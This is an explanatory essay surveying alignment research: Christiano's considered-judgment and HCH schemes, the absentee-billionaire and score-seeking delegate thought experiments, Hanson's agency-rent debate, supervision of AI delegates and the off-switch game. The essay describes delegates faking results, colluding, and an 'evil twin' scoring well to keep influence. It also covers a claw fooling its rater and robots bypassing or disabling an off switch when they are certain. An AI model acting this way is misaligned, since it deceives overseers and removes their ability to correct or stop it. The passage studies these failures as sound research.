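A different question might read, "Answer yes exactly when J returns no to this question." If J returns "yes" with probability p, she answers "yes" with probability 1 − p. The equation then requires p = 1 − p, so her considered judgment exists, but it is "yes" or "no" with probability 1/2 each. No J that always gives the same answer could satisfy the equation, which is why the theorem needs randomness.

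Now suppose the question is "Repeat what J returns." If J returns "yes" with probability p, so does she, and the equation becomes p = p. Every value of p satisfies it, so the definition doesn't determine J's answer. Ordinary questions can have the same defect. Suppose she decides whether a bridge is safe by asking J whether the engineer's report is reliable, and decides whether the report is reliable by asking J whether the bridge is safe. J can then consistently answer "yes" to both questions or "no" to both. Chess without a move limit can also have this problem, since a loop of positions can take any value instead of counting as a draw.

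### Turning the definition into a program

Nobody could compute J by having the person work through every question, because every few days of work would require more work on other questions. Christiano replaces this further work with a prediction. The program keeps a log, L, of past questions, each followed by the answer she reached. To compute J for a new question, it adds the question to the log and has the predictor forecast the next entry.

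With 1% probability, the program also generates a random question for the person to work on; otherwise it does nothing more. She spends her few days on the question, and the program makes a single prediction each time she calls J. It then adds the question and her answer to the log. If the predictor is perfect, it correctly predicts what she would write in answer to any question, so J = Rᴶ.

If each round of work takes two days, one person working without rest could support a machine that submits roughly 50 questions a day. At the warehouse's rate of one consultation in 100,000, she could support 50,000 questions a day. Even when the program consults her, she works on a different question from the one the machine submitted, so she has no more say in the decision at hand than the warehouse's overseer does.

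This first version fails once the predictor makes any mistakes, because random files are almost all gibberish. Suppose one in 100,000 makes sense. A predictor could get every sensible question wrong and every meaningless one right, and still be correct 99.999% of the time. The warehouse avoided this problem because its coin picked from decisions the robots really faced.

Random questions also bring back the danger that a person will react strangely to a nearly impossible event. Christiano's example is someone who flips 100,000 coins and finds that they spell out a meaningful question about the methodology of science. He connects this danger to problems Wei Dai and Vladimir Slepnev raised with an earlier definition of enlightened judgment.

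He fixes this by having the predictor learn which questions come up as well as how she answers them. The program starts each log entry with a 0 if a question and its answer follow, or a 1 if only a question follows. In the 1% of cases that involve the person, the program now does the following:

1. It answers the machine's actual question, by predicting what would follow a 0 and that question.
2. It puts a 1 at the end of the log and has the predictor guess the next question. This guess becomes the practice question.
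3. The person works on the practice question for a few days and calls J whenever she likes.
4. The program picks at random one of the questions that J answered during steps 1 and 3.
5. With probability 1/2, the program adds a 0, the practice question and her answer to the log. Otherwise it adds a 1 and the question it picked in step 4.

Suppose she is working out whether a robot should take a shortcut, and she asks J how long it takes to repair a conveyor belt. That question may enter the log with a 1 in front of it, and a later practice question may then be about belt repairs. If the predictor is good, she practises on the same kinds of questions that J has to answer, in the same proportions.

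The repair works on average, but a good average can still hide errors on particular questions. If she calls J 50 times for each practice question, the program picks from 51 questions, and only one is the machine's own. About 98% of the practice questions will be ones she asked along the way, so the predictor could get all of the machine's own questions wrong and lose only two percentage points of accuracy. A two-point penalty is much better than one of 0.001 points, and the program could increase it by picking the machine's questions more often. But a rare and important question would still have almost no effect on the predictor's score.

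Small errors in the predictor can also grow if she relies heavily on J. Suppose she works out a yes-or-no question for herself one time in 100 and copies J the other 99 times, and that her own work leads to "yes" 80% of the time. With a perfect predictor, this small amount of independent work is enough to fix the probability of "yes" at 80%, the only solution to p = 0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × p. But if the predictor overstates the chance of "yes" by a tenth of a percentage point, the equation becomes p = 0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × (p + 0.001), which gives almost 90%. If she did her own work half the time, the result would be off by only a tenth of a point. So the quality of J depends on how much thinking she does without it, as well as on the predictor.

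Christiano presented the scheme as a case with a strong assumption and a strong conclusion. With a realistic predictor, he would aim for something less than considered judgment. He thought this would take many new ideas, but was optimistic that predictors well below human ability could still produce reasonable behavior.

### Humans consulting HCH

Christiano later shortened the idea and named it HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". In the version posted on LessWrong, *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018), a man called Hugh has a machine that answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano called this the best way he knew to specify "a human's enlightened judgment" precisely, though he said it had plenty of problems.

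HCH satisfies the same equation as J, but Christiano no longer says how long the person works or what else the person may use. In a comment on the post, Rafael Harth treats HCH as a family of schemes that differ in the human and in the time each copy has to think. He adds that Hugh's clock would have to stop whenever Hugh consulted the machine and stay stopped until the copies below him had finished.

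Another commenter, Richard Kennaway, asked how the process could ever end. If Hugh answers a question by asking the machine, every copy of him will do the same, and nobody will work on the question itself. This is the same problem as the question "repeat what J returns". The commenter Vaniver replied that whether the process ends depends on Hugh's strategy. Hugh might notice that he could prove a difficult conjecture if he had three lemmas, and ask the machine for each of them separately. Each copy does the same with its lemma until the pieces are small enough to prove directly. Hugh can also record how far he has divided a question, to help him catch loops.

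No one can build HCH itself, so Christiano defines versions that people could build. If P is a prediction algorithm, HCHᴾ is P's prediction of what a human would say after consulting HCHᴾ. The program with the log is a system of this kind. In another version, max-HCHᴬ, a learning algorithm A searches for the answer that a human would rate most highly after consulting max-HCHᴬ. A third version is a market's estimate of what a human would say after consulting the market.

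HCHᴾ differs from P's prediction of HCH. Christiano expects it to make worse predictions, but people can train it. A person can consult the current system and show what she would say, but nobody can consult the infinite chain of copies to find out what HCH would say. *Humans consulting HCH*, an earlier version of the post on Arbital, makes the same point about ratings. An algorithm that sought the highest rating from HCH would probably choose better actions than max-HCHᴬ, but conventional methods couldn't train it because no one could give it feedback on those ratings.

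None of these versions can be more capable than the algorithm inside it. Christiano guesses that max-HCHᴬ could match its algorithm and that the other two probably couldn't. He also sees a conflict between capability and safety, because a guarded person refuses to rely on answers she can't check, which keeps the system closer to her interests but makes it less capable.

The LessWrong post belongs to a series on iterated amplification, a method that approaches HCH in rounds. A person works with many copies of a weak assistant, developers train a new assistant to approximate what the person and the copies do together, and then the person works with copies of the new one. In the chess example, an assistant that recognizes only checkmates leads to one that sees them a move ahead, then two moves ahead, and so on. The method handles the other small questions less well. If the first assistant answers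 "yes" to "Answer yes exactly when J returns no", the next answers "no", the one after that "yes", and the answers never settle. If the question is to repeat what the assistant says, every later assistant gives the first one's answer. Working in rounds therefore removes some of the freedom in the definition, but the result can still depend on an arbitrary starting point.

### Whether anyone's reflection is good enough

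Christiano concedes that if a four-year-old went through the same procedure, her considered judgment about political economy would probably be no better than her first reaction, because she wouldn't know what to ask J. An adult with only a few seconds for each question would do badly too. So an adult with a few days might also fall short, and a wiser person might look back and say that the procedure was sound but the people who used it weren't smart enough.

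Christiano replies that there may be a threshold. An adult knows to ask, "How should I approach this question?" and has time over a few days to use what J returns. She can ask which methods and experiments to try and which considerations she has missed. The four-year-old would play terrible chess even with the help of her considered judgment, while an adult would probably play perfectly. He thinks there is a good chance that adults are above the threshold in general. If they aren't, he says their considered judgment at least seems likely to be much wiser than they are now.

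The chess example supports this only for questions with an ending that everyone can recognize. The adult plays perfectly because she can identify a checkmate and work backward from it. A question about what a society owes its poorest members has no such ending. If she lacks an idea that a wiser person would have, J can supply it only if she would come up with it while working on another question.

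Slepnev, who posts on LessWrong as cousin_it, asked Christiano to show how optimistic he was by naming the hardest problem that a ten-level HCH could solve. Each person in it would think for one day and could ask the level below ten questions. Christiano estimated that it could go from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, at least if people could pass along pointers to earlier work. He said that the answer depended on the human and was hard to know, and that most people weren't so optimistic.

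The full arrangement contains about 1.1 billion days of thought, or three million years. But no one in it thinks for more than a day, and Slepnev objected that a day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus. The disagreement is about whether people can divide understanding into pieces that small. A proof often divides well, because someone can use a lemma without knowing how another person proved it. But someone judging whether a whole theory makes sense may need to hold most of it in her head at once. Harth commented that whether HCH would be superintelligent if each copy had an hour depends on a version of the factored cognition hypothesis, the idea that people can solve hard problems by breaking them into small, mostly separate tasks.

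The copies of Hugh are also all the same person, so consulting a billion of them removes the mistakes he makes at random but not the ones he makes every time. Christiano's definition allows for a friend's advice, which would help a little.

Good reflection also can't supply facts that nobody has collected. A person asked for the exact weight of Mars might have no way to find it in a few days. Christiano doesn't think this matters for a machine that uses the person's judgment to decide what to do. If the machine needs a fact, the person may answer that it should run an experiment, which a machine with better judgment would also have to do.

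### Harmful answers that confirm themselves

Some answers might satisfy the equation because of their effect on the person who reads them. Christiano imagines a "virus", V, an answer that makes anyone who reads it answer V as well. If J answered every question with V, the person consulting it would too, and J = Rᴶ would hold. In the comments on *Humans Consulting HCH*, Slepnev raised the same possibility and a less exotic one, in which HCH is irrationally convinced that God exists but that no one can communicate the proof.

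Christiano thought the extreme case was unlikely, because people can answer some questions without J and probably wouldn't answer those with V. There may also be no answer with such power. But he accepted that milder corruption could spread through a network of related questions even if it copied itself imperfectly.

A simple model shows when the equation also has a solution with corrupted answers. Suppose the person calls J 20 times for each question, and each corrupted answer she reads has a chance c of corrupting her own. If a share v of J's answers are corrupted, the share of hers is 1 − (1 − cv)²⁰, and the equation requires the two shares to be equal. Zero corruption is always a solution, and it is the only one if c is 1%. If c is 10%, there is a second solution, in which about 82% of all answers are corrupted, and the definition includes no rule for choosing between the two. In general,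 the corrupted solution exists only when the number of calls multiplied by c is greater than one.

Christiano's main reply is that people can examine their own reasoning in as much detail as they like. Before each step, the person can ask J whether the step might introduce an error. She can also repeat a comparison in several ways, or ask whether looking at an answer might lead her into a mistake. He compares this to computing with unreliable parts, where the crucial issue is whether error correction introduces more errors than it removes. In the model above, checks that double the calls to 40 eliminate the bad solution if they reduce c from 10% to 1%, but make things worse if they reduce it only to 8%. But J also answers the checking questions, so if J is badly corrupted, the checks are corrupted too.

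Searching for the best answer carries a further risk. Suppose she wants the best plan for getting to the moon. She looks for one herself, then asks J the same question and keeps whichever plan is better. If her own search finds the best plan with probability s, and J returns it with probability p, she gets it with probability s + (1 − s)p. The equation sets this equal to p, and the only solution is p = 1, even if her search succeeds only once in a million attempts. But "best" here means the plan she prefers when she compares two, so if a wrong plan is persuasive enough to win every comparison, the same equation makes J return it. Christiano calls this method dangerous. If careful checking can't catch such failures, he would restrict the person to questions that always lead to simpler ones, as in the chess example.

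In his reply to Slepnev, he put more of the burden on the designers. When questions can lead back to themselves, he wrote, there is a whole class of solutions, and someone has to rule out the bad ones instead of counting on a method that finds the good one by magic. *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems*, a post that mentions some of Christiano's designs, gives a general reason for this caution. A person who seeks a reflective equilibrium in her moral views stops when she no longer wants to change anything. Only her own views determine when she has finished, so a mistake in how she begins can easily lead her to settle on the wrong ones, such as a dogma that forbids anyone to question it and is therefore very stable under reflection.

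### A single brain and an unlimited computer

Christiano had already tried to specify a goal through a person's reflection. *Indirect normativity*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the general approach of giving an AI values by referring to, for example, what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions, instead of listing the values. Christiano's short formula in *Indirect decision theory* defines the utility of a possible world as how good he would judge it after an idealized process of reflection.

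Christiano's *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012) made this approach precise. He claimed that it was, as far as he knew, the first exact specification of a goal that was "not terrible", meaning that pursuing it without any restrictions wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences. He didn't think it was an adequate solution to alignment.

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* summarizes the proposal as follows. The designers specify a mathematical model of one human brain and an environment in which that brain spends centuries reflecting on the nature of the good. The AI's utility function, which scores how good each outcome is, is defined as whatever the brain comes up with. No one has to run the centuries of thought. The summary compares the definition to the number of primes below 2 raised to the power 2¹⁰⁰, which is easy to define but hard to compute. The AI would reason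 about the likely result, much as a mathematician can estimate the number of primes without counting them.

Each of the three definitions specifies a different person in a different situation.

| Definition | Which human | What data identify the person | Under what conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considered judgment (J) | One real person, who continues to work with the machine | A log of her answers to practice questions | A few days for each question, with a computer, friends, experiments and J |
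| HCH | Any person the designers choose | None in the ideal, which assumes perfect imitation; HCHᴾ needs examples of the person's answers | No fixed time, with a machine that imitates the person |
| The 2012 proposal | One brain | Images of the brain, and a search for a model that explains them | Centuries of reflection in a simulated environment with an unlimited computer |

The data matter because an exact definition may be useless to the AI that has to follow it. Suppose the designers replace the brain images with a cryptographic hash, a short code that identifies the images but can't feasibly be turned back into them. The definition still picks out the same brain, so the utility function is unchanged. But the AI can't learn anything about people from the hash, so it can't even conclude that torturing them is probably bad. Real images contain more usable information than a hash, but an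 early AI might not be able to extract it.

Christiano answered that the AI could notice how well people predict one another and use their understanding, or ask them. But the definition includes no person for the AI to ask, and the AI's designers would have to explain how it would come to ask useful questions and understand the replies. The program that computes J has an advantage here, because the log contains the person's own answers in a form the predictor can use, and she keeps adding to it.

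Someone who finds herself with an unlimited computer can tell that her situation is hypothetical, since the computer is even stronger evidence of this than coins that spell out a question. Christiano said that discovering this would change his views about how much people in hypothetical situations matter. If her values are partly selfish, she may also tell the AI to benefit her simulated self instead of the living person. Centuries of isolation could make her bored or resentful, or change her values in ways she would never have accepted at the start. Christiano expected her to use the computer to create a pleasant environment and a community to work with, but a mistake in those early choices could affect everything that followed.

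A few days of ordinary life avoid most of these problems but limit what the person can consider in any one round of thought. Neither J = Rᴶ nor the 2012 definition can determine how long she should think or whom she should consult, because each choice produces a different definition, and the definitions may give conflicting answers. *On the limits of idealized values*, an essay on the view that what is valuable for a person depends on what she would value under ideal conditions, argues that people can give different degrees of authority to different idealization processes. What a person's hypothetical selves would value has authority over her only if she chooses to give it that authority. For a machine that acts on behalf of many people, someone would have to choose the person and the conditions before the first question was entered in the log, and the answers would also apply to people who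 would have chosen differently.

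## Delegates whose principal is almost always away

Knowing what a person would decide on reflection is of little use unless someone carries out the decision, and whoever does may have other aims. Economists call the person who delegates a task the principal. Christiano wrote two thought experiments about principals who can barely check their delegates' work, and in both, people take the place of AI systems.

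### Ten minutes a day

In *The absentee billionaire*, a rich man named Hugh wakes for ten minutes a day, spends $10 million, and sleeps the rest of the time. His goal might be to preserve the rainforest or to build the world's tallest building. The puzzle is to design a system that determines what he looks up, whom he talks to and where he sends the money. The designers can give Hugh an instruction manual and spend a few hours explaining it, but they can't help him after that.

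Hugh has $3.65 billion a year to spend and ten minutes a day, or about 61 hours a year, to think about it. If he gave the money away in grants of $100,000, he would make 100 grants a day and have six seconds for each. He knows only what he can read or hear in those ten minutes. He rewards people by paying them and can stop paying anyone who disappoints him, but he may never recover the money they have already spent.

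The people Hugh hires have their own projects and reasons. He would like to pay them to adopt his goals completely, at no more cost or trouble than hiring them for similar work. Christiano calls this "perfect delegation", and a system succeeds if Hugh does nearly as well with it as he would with perfect delegation. He could then hire the best team available and go back to sleep, while the team looked for opportunities and hired others on the same terms.

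Unless delegation is perfect, each new layer of staff brings the problem back. Suppose Hugh pays a director for every hectare of rainforest she protects, and satellite images confirm that the trees are standing. She can earn her money by buying remote forest that nobody was going to cut down. Hugh could hire an auditor to check for this, but then he has to find out whether the auditor is any good. If every layer between Hugh and the forest preserved 80% of what he wanted, five layers would preserve about a third.

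Christiano thought the puzzle could be solved, but he gave no solution in this post and promised a partial one in later posts. In practice, he wrote, people leave decisions to capable individuals they trust. The Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker, was then relying on its small size and on staff whose values were close to its own. Hugh would have to choose such people in interviews of a few minutes, and the method gets harder as the staff grows.

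Christiano is interested in Hugh partly because of AI. He expects the world to outpace people as much as ours outpaces Hugh unless they take care to avoid it, with machines making decisions too fast and too often for anyone to oversee directly. He admits that the analogy isn't entirely straightforward.

### People who care only about their score

Hugh's employees have mixed motives, and some may be honest or fond of rainforests. *Modeling AI control with humans* describes a case without this source of hope. A user has a simulation of a human and can run as many copies as her hardware allows. She and the simulated person exchange messages as strings of bits, and she sees only what he sends. At any time she can score him, stop him, or save his current state and restart him from it later.

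He is a normal person in a world much like ours, except for his one motive. He does whatever maximizes

E[next score | the next score is not ⊥],

where E means the expected value and ⊥ is a blank score. The condition means that he ignores any possibility of a blank. Suppose the user reads one report in a hundred, picked at random after he has written it, and gives the others a blank. He plans only for the case in which she reads his report, so he works equally hard on all of them. This is the same economy that the coin provides in the warehouse. But he also cares about nothing beyond the next score, so she can't keep him honest by appealing to his reputation.

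With snapshots, the user can undo far more than Hugh can. She can ask the simulated person a question, discard that copy, and put a different question to a fresh copy that has no memory of the first. She could mix the question she cares about with a thousand whose answers she already knows. But she can't undo anything she does in the real world on his advice.

Christiano's standard of success is close to perfect delegation. He compares the user's system with one built from simulations that cost the same and have the same abilities, but want to be as helpful as possible to whoever is at the other end of the channel. He wants the score-seekers to be almost as useful as these helpers. He would be happy if a task took them 10% longer, or even three times as long, but would find a system that took a thousand times as long interesting rather than satisfactory.

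The two kinds of simulation differ only in what they want, so comparing them isolates the effect of motive. The score-seeker understands the user's language and knows roughly what people care about, so a machine's ignorance of human values can't explain his failures. The comparison also shows that the harm from a principal's absence depends on what her delegates want. A user with helpful delegates loses little by leaving most of their reports unread. If her delegates are score-seekers, the reports she leaves unread are useful only if the delegates expected that she might read them and would recognize bad work.

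If she asks for a bridge design and can't follow the engineering, the score-seeker gives her the design she will score highest, which may only look safe. She can run another copy as a reviewer and reward it for each flaw it finds, but it will report imaginary flaws if she can't tell them from real ones. She could wait to see whether the bridge stands up before scoring the design, but that would be slow, and dangerous for the people on the bridge. To get good work out of score-seekers, she needs some way to turn questions she can't judge into ones she can.

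Christiano thinks most existing learning algorithms fit this model. Supervised learning corresponds to scoring the simulated person during training and then using a snapshot of him, while online learning corresponds to continuing to score him. Christiano infers that a robust solution to alignment should also solve the problem of the greedy humans. He is much less sure that a solution to the greedy humans problem would also solve alignment. Replacing each simulated person with a reinforcement learner, a program that learns to maximize reward, would immediately give a candidate for an aligned system, but new problems could appear when someone built it.

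One reason is that the AI may not be much like a person. People can imagine themselves in one another's place, but an AI could be brilliant at computation and still poor at understanding people. It could also be far more capable than any person. Christiano suggests imagining a civilization of geniuses at the other end of the channel, thinking for years in each second of the simulation. Ideally, a solution would work in both cases.

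Christiano adds an "evil twin" to the simulation to represent a training failure that a single score-seeker doesn't capture. At each step the user deals with one of two people at random, and she gradually shifts the odds towards whichever has scored better. One wants a high score. The other, the evil twin, wants to influence the user's world, and scores well so that she will keep consulting him. If both give equally good answers, the odds stay at 50–50 however long she tests them, and the twin has an even chance of being the one she consults when it matters most. Christiano doesn't think such a model is likely, but he thinks a scheme that can't cope with one has a significant chance of other serious problems.

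### Paying delegates to catch one another

A principal who can't check her delegates might get them to check each other. In *Delegating to a mixed crowd*, Christiano sketched what he called a very rough proposal for doing this. He imagines ten programs, each about as able as a person. One or two are probably helpful, and the others may be malicious.

Each program starts with a budget of points, which it can spend on extra computing power. Any program can propose an action, such as an instruction to a robot, and claim that the principal would approve of it. It also estimates what she would pay for the work. If no other program successfully challenges the claim, the action goes ahead and the proposer collects the payment. A challenge leads to an argument, which the principal judges. If the challenger wins, the action doesn't happen and the proposer must compensate the challenger.

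These arguments could be very frequent and very complicated, and the principal has almost no time for them. Christiano proposes that the programs bet points on what she would believe if she heard them out, so that she could concentrate on the claims they seriously disagree about. He suggests that the method might also work with people, if the arguments themselves worked with people. Hugh could spend five minutes on each disputed grant if his staff disputed two of his hundred a day, but only thirty seconds on each if they disputed twenty.

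Christiano didn't know whether the scheme would work, and guessed that it would work exactly when the arguments did. If a false claim is easy to make and takes an hour to refute, Hugh will often rule for the wrong side. Such mistakes would compound, because the winners could use their points to buy computing power and prepare the next argument. An honest program could propose a change to the rules, but it would need enough points left to convince the principal that the rules needed changing.

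The scheme is even weaker if all the delegates are self-interested, because they may collude. Suppose a manager plans to pocket one of Hugh's $100,000 grants, and Hugh pays $10,000 for a successful challenge. If three colleagues notice, the manager can pay each of them $20,000 to keep quiet and still have $40,000 left.

It would be simpler to find out which programs want to help and get rid of the rest. Christiano agrees that whether a program wants to help is the most important issue, and says the arguments might be used to settle it. But this may be especially hard to settle, and perhaps no program reliably wants to help in every situation.

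### Whether cleverer delegates cost their principal more

People have always delegated to others they couldn't watch, and economists have studied the results at length. The economist Robin Hanson argued in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that this research gives little reason to expect disaster from capable AI. He was answering a later essay by Christiano, in which machine learning makes it ever easier to pursue whatever people can measure. Hugh's position resembles one of the essay's predictions, in which investors are surrounded by advisers who manipulate them into thinking they have had an impact.

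Hanson's argument depends on what economists call agency rents, the extra income a delegate earns because the principal and rival delegates can't see everything he knows and does. Suppose Hugh funds a project worth $100,000 to him if it succeeds. It succeeds 90% of the time if the manager works hard and 50% of the time if he doesn't, and hard work costs the manager the equivalent of $10,000. Hugh can see only whether the project succeeds, so he offers a bonus for success. Hard work raises the manager's chance of getting the bonus by 40 percentage points, so it is worth his while only if the bonus is at least $25,000. With that bonus, he earns $22,500 on average for $10,000 worth of effort, a rent of $12,500. Hugh is left with $67,500 on average, compared with $80,000 under perfect delegation, a loss of about 16%.

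A genius in the same job would earn the same rent, because the manager in the model already makes the best possible choice for himself. This is close to Hanson's main point. Economists usually assume perfectly rational delegates, and their models still typically produce limited rents and losses. They have found many things that make delegation harder, including hidden actions, noisy information about results and delegates who can easily coordinate, but greater intelligence isn't one of them. Hanson asks the reader to imagine a twelve-year-old monarch who needs advisers, and suspects the child would do better with cleverer ones.

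Christiano replied in the comments that these models make the principal infinitely clever too. If she has ordinary limits, he expects a gap in ability to act like a gap in information, which economists agree is costly. He added that the child suffers when the neighboring king gets cleverer advisers, because keeping up with him means deferring more to advisers the child can't understand. Hanson answered that a few models combine a limited principal with perfectly rational delegates, and that those models don't show huge additional rents. He asked for a concrete model in which relative intelligence causes the harm.

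Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson looked for such models and asked contract theorists about them. They found only two papers in which the principal's reasoning was more limited than the delegate's. They also pointed out that the results depend heavily on each model's details. For instance, in the example above, Hugh's rent would disappear if the manager could pay him $12,500 for the job in advance.

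Carlier and Davidson also object that nearly all such models assume the principal knows every action open to the delegate. Suppose the manager can fake a success with $2,000 worth of effort, the fake fools Hugh 90% of the time, and Hugh has never thought of this possibility. The manager averages $20,500 by faking and $12,500 by working honestly, so he fakes. Hugh pays him $22,500 on average and gets nothing in return. This loss follows from the assumption that Hugh overlooked something, which is why Carlier and Davidson doubted that adding such actions to a model would teach anyone much. A modeler has to decide in advance which actions exist, and nobody knows what actions a far more capable system would find.

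Hanson did not change his view. He wrote that real principals overlook things all the time, so economists would have good reason to include this in their models if models that leave it out failed to explain many real cases. But Christiano told Carlier and Davidson that his scenario doesn't need unusually high rents. He said AI systems could earn ordinary rents and accumulate them until they had more influence over the future than people did. The models cover how much a delegate can extract, but not what he later does with it.

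Hanson's argument counts against the idea that cleverness alone ruins delegation, but it does little to solve Hugh's problem, which is that he sleeps through nearly everything his delegates do. Hanson himself lists hidden actions among the things that make delegation worse for the principal. The thought experiments also keep the delegates' ability at the human level, so the problems they describe would be hard even if Hanson were right about intelligence.

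*Of Models and Tin-Men* (Phelps and Ranson, 2023) offers a little direct evidence about AI delegates. It tested agents based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a simple online shopping task, and agents based on both models overrode their principal's objectives. GPT-3.5 responded with more nuance to changes in who knew what, while GPT-4 stuck more rigidly to its earlier training, so the more capable model wasn't simply a better or worse delegate. Both models are several generations old, and one shopping task is a narrow basis for conclusions about the far more capable systems that worry Christiano.

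### What the principal gives up by being away

Hugh wants delegates who adopt his goals as their own and pursue them while he sleeps. Tallinn and Ngo, in *Automating Supervision of AI Delegates*, argue for a more modest aligned delegate that tries to do only what its principal intends, within the tasks she has given it. It makes many decisions without her, but it has no lasting goals outside those tasks and doesn't override an explicit instruction to stop. A system that pursued her deeper values might conclude that it understood them better than she did, and then disobey her or hide information from her.

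This restraint can lead to losses, more often when the principal is absent. Suppose Hugh tells a delegate to buy one stretch of forest, and the delegate learns that the neighboring stretch will go to a logging company by evening. Under perfect delegation, the delegate would buy both. A delegate who is aligned in Tallinn and Ngo's sense would buy the second only if he could reasonably read that purchase into his instructions, and Hugh isn't awake to extend them. The broader Hugh makes the instructions to avoid such losses, the more he relies on the delegate's own view of what Hugh wants.

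Tallinn and Ngo pair delegation with supervision, meaning that people continuously monitor and evaluate what the delegates do. Supervision lets a principal catch particular mistakes, but it also affects the goals that later systems learn. In one example, developers train a system to follow instructions in a virtual world full of traps that would incapacitate it. A system that avoids traps to finish its tasks gets nearly the same reward as one that pursues survival for its own sake, so training might produce either. If the developers sometimes tell the system to walk into a trap and reward it for doing so, the two kinds of system no longer get similar rewards.

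Developers can't anticipate all such cases, so Tallinn and Ngo want users to keep evaluating systems in use and developers to train later systems on the results. Users could report when a system misunderstood them. They could also mark it down for acting without instructions, even if what it did was useful. It is much easier to judge whether anyone asked for an action than to judge its long-term effects. Hugh could do some of this in ten minutes, because he can tell whether he authorized a payment even if he can't tell whether it helped the rainforest.

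Reward models learn to imitate human evaluations, so a small amount of human feedback can guide a lot of training. But Tallinn and Ngo report that in experiments, once people stopped providing new feedback, the systems in training eventually found undesirable behavior that the reward model still scored highly. This is a stronger reason to keep a human involved than anything in the warehouse example, where the coin keeps new answers coming. A principal can miss nearly every decision and still correct the system's idea of what she wants, as long as she keeps judging some of them.

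Competition pushes principals to stop supervising. Once AI systems plan better than people do, a system that never waits for people will be faster than a closely supervised rival. Tallinn and Ngo see an early, limited form of this in high-frequency trading. In the Flash Crash of 2010, trading algorithms caught in a feedback loop made prices plunge within minutes. The algorithms were simple and weren't pursuing goals of their own, but events moved too fast for supervision to help.

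Staying awake would not solve all of Hugh's problems either. In one experiment that Tallinn and Ngo describe, a person rewarded an AI system for grasping a ball with a robotic claw. The system learned to put the claw between the camera and the ball. The person judging the attempts rewarded this because, from the camera's angle, the claw appeared to be holding the ball.

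## A robot that can be switched off

Christiano's warehouse robots do what they predict their overseer would want, but she has no way to stop them. An off switch would help only if the robots left it alone, and a robot with a goal has a reason to interfere with it. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." A robot can act on this without a survival instinct, as long as it can work out that it will fetch less coffee once it is off.

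Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, looked for conditions under which a robot would leave its switch alone. (Russell is one of the colleagues.) In their model, a robot tries to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. It has one action in mind and three options:

- It can act at once, bypassing the human. Disabling the switch is one way to do this.
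- It can switch itself off.
- It can tell the human what it plans to do and wait. She then lets it go ahead or switches it off.

U is the value of the action to the human, with switching the robot off worth zero. The human knows U, while the robot can only assign probabilities to its possible values. Both get the same payoff, so the robot disables its switch only when it calculates that this is better for her. In Baum and Laux's terms, she is a gate if the robot waits for her decision, but the robot chooses whether to wait.

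### What waiting is worth

Suppose an office robot finds a stack of old papers in a cupboard and plans to shred them. There is an 80% chance that they are rubbish, in which case shredding them frees space worth 10 to the owner. Otherwise she still needs them, and she loses 20 if they are shredded.

If the robot shreds the papers without asking, the average result is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If it switches itself off, the result is zero. If it waits, the owner lets it shred rubbish and stops it from shredding anything she needs, so the average is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. Waiting is therefore better by 4 than shredding without asking, which is the better of the other two options.

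The same reasoning works for any action. A rational owner allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting yields max(U, 0), the larger of U and zero. Its average is E[max(U, 0)]. A robot that doesn't wait has to choose between acting, worth E[U] on average, and switching off, worth zero. The value of waiting is the difference:

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This is never negative, because max(U, 0) is always at least as large as both U and zero. Its average is therefore at least as large as both E[U] and zero, the expected values of the robot's two alternatives. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the standard result that free information can't make a rational decision worse on average.

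If the robot is certain of U, or even just of whether U is positive or negative, Δ is zero, because the owner will only do what the robot would have done anyway. Waiting is strictly better only if the robot thinks U could be positive or negative. With a rational owner, a robot that is certain neither gains nor loses by waiting, so it won't necessarily disable its switch, but the slightest disadvantage to waiting would be enough to make it act alone.

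The value of waiting also shrinks gradually as the robot learns more. In the shredding example, U has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 12. If the robot's belief about U were a bell curve with that mean and standard deviation, waiting would be worth about 3.1. If the standard deviation were 6 instead, waiting would be worth 0.9, and if it were 2, only 0.02.

Designers can't solve this by making the robot as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave a robot a noisy estimate of what its owner wanted and varied how much it trusted the estimate. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty gave it more reason to wait but made it less useful. The loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from, because an unsure robot is worse at picking which one to propose.

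### An owner who makes mistakes

The robot waits because the owner's decision gives it information about U. If she pressed the switch at random one time in ten, regardless of what the robot was about to shred, her decision would give it no such information. Waiting would then yield 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 on average, less than the 4 the robot could expect from acting without waiting.

Real owners fall between this and perfect rationality. Suppose she gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the papers are rubbish or not. When they are rubbish, she allows the shredding with probability 1 − e, which adds 0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) to the average. When she needs them, she allows it by mistake with probability e, which subtracts 0.2 × 20 × e. Waiting is then worth 8 − 12e. Acting is still worth 4, so the robot should bypass her if e is more than one third.

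A constant error rate is a pessimistic assumption about the owner, because people usually take more care when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues let her errors depend on the stakes: she allows the action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable owner. If β is 10, she stops useful shredding 27% of the time but allows harmful shredding only 12% of the time, and waiting is worth about 5.4. If β is 20, the two error rates rise to 38% and 27%. Waiting is then worth 3.9, and the robot does slightly better by acting without waiting for her.

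People would sometimes want this. One of the paper's examples is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. It would be irresponsible for the car to offer the child an off switch, because the car has information about what it is supposed to do that the toddler lacks.

But a robot that is certain has a reason to bypass any adult who might make a mistake. If it is sure that the papers are rubbish, it expects 10 from shredding them and only 10 × (1 − e) from waiting for her decision, where e is her chance of error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reports a similar result in a model where the robot learns the human's preferences from signals she sends. The robot never disables its switch if she is fully rational, but if she isn't, it has a reason to leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

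### A robot that can find out for itself

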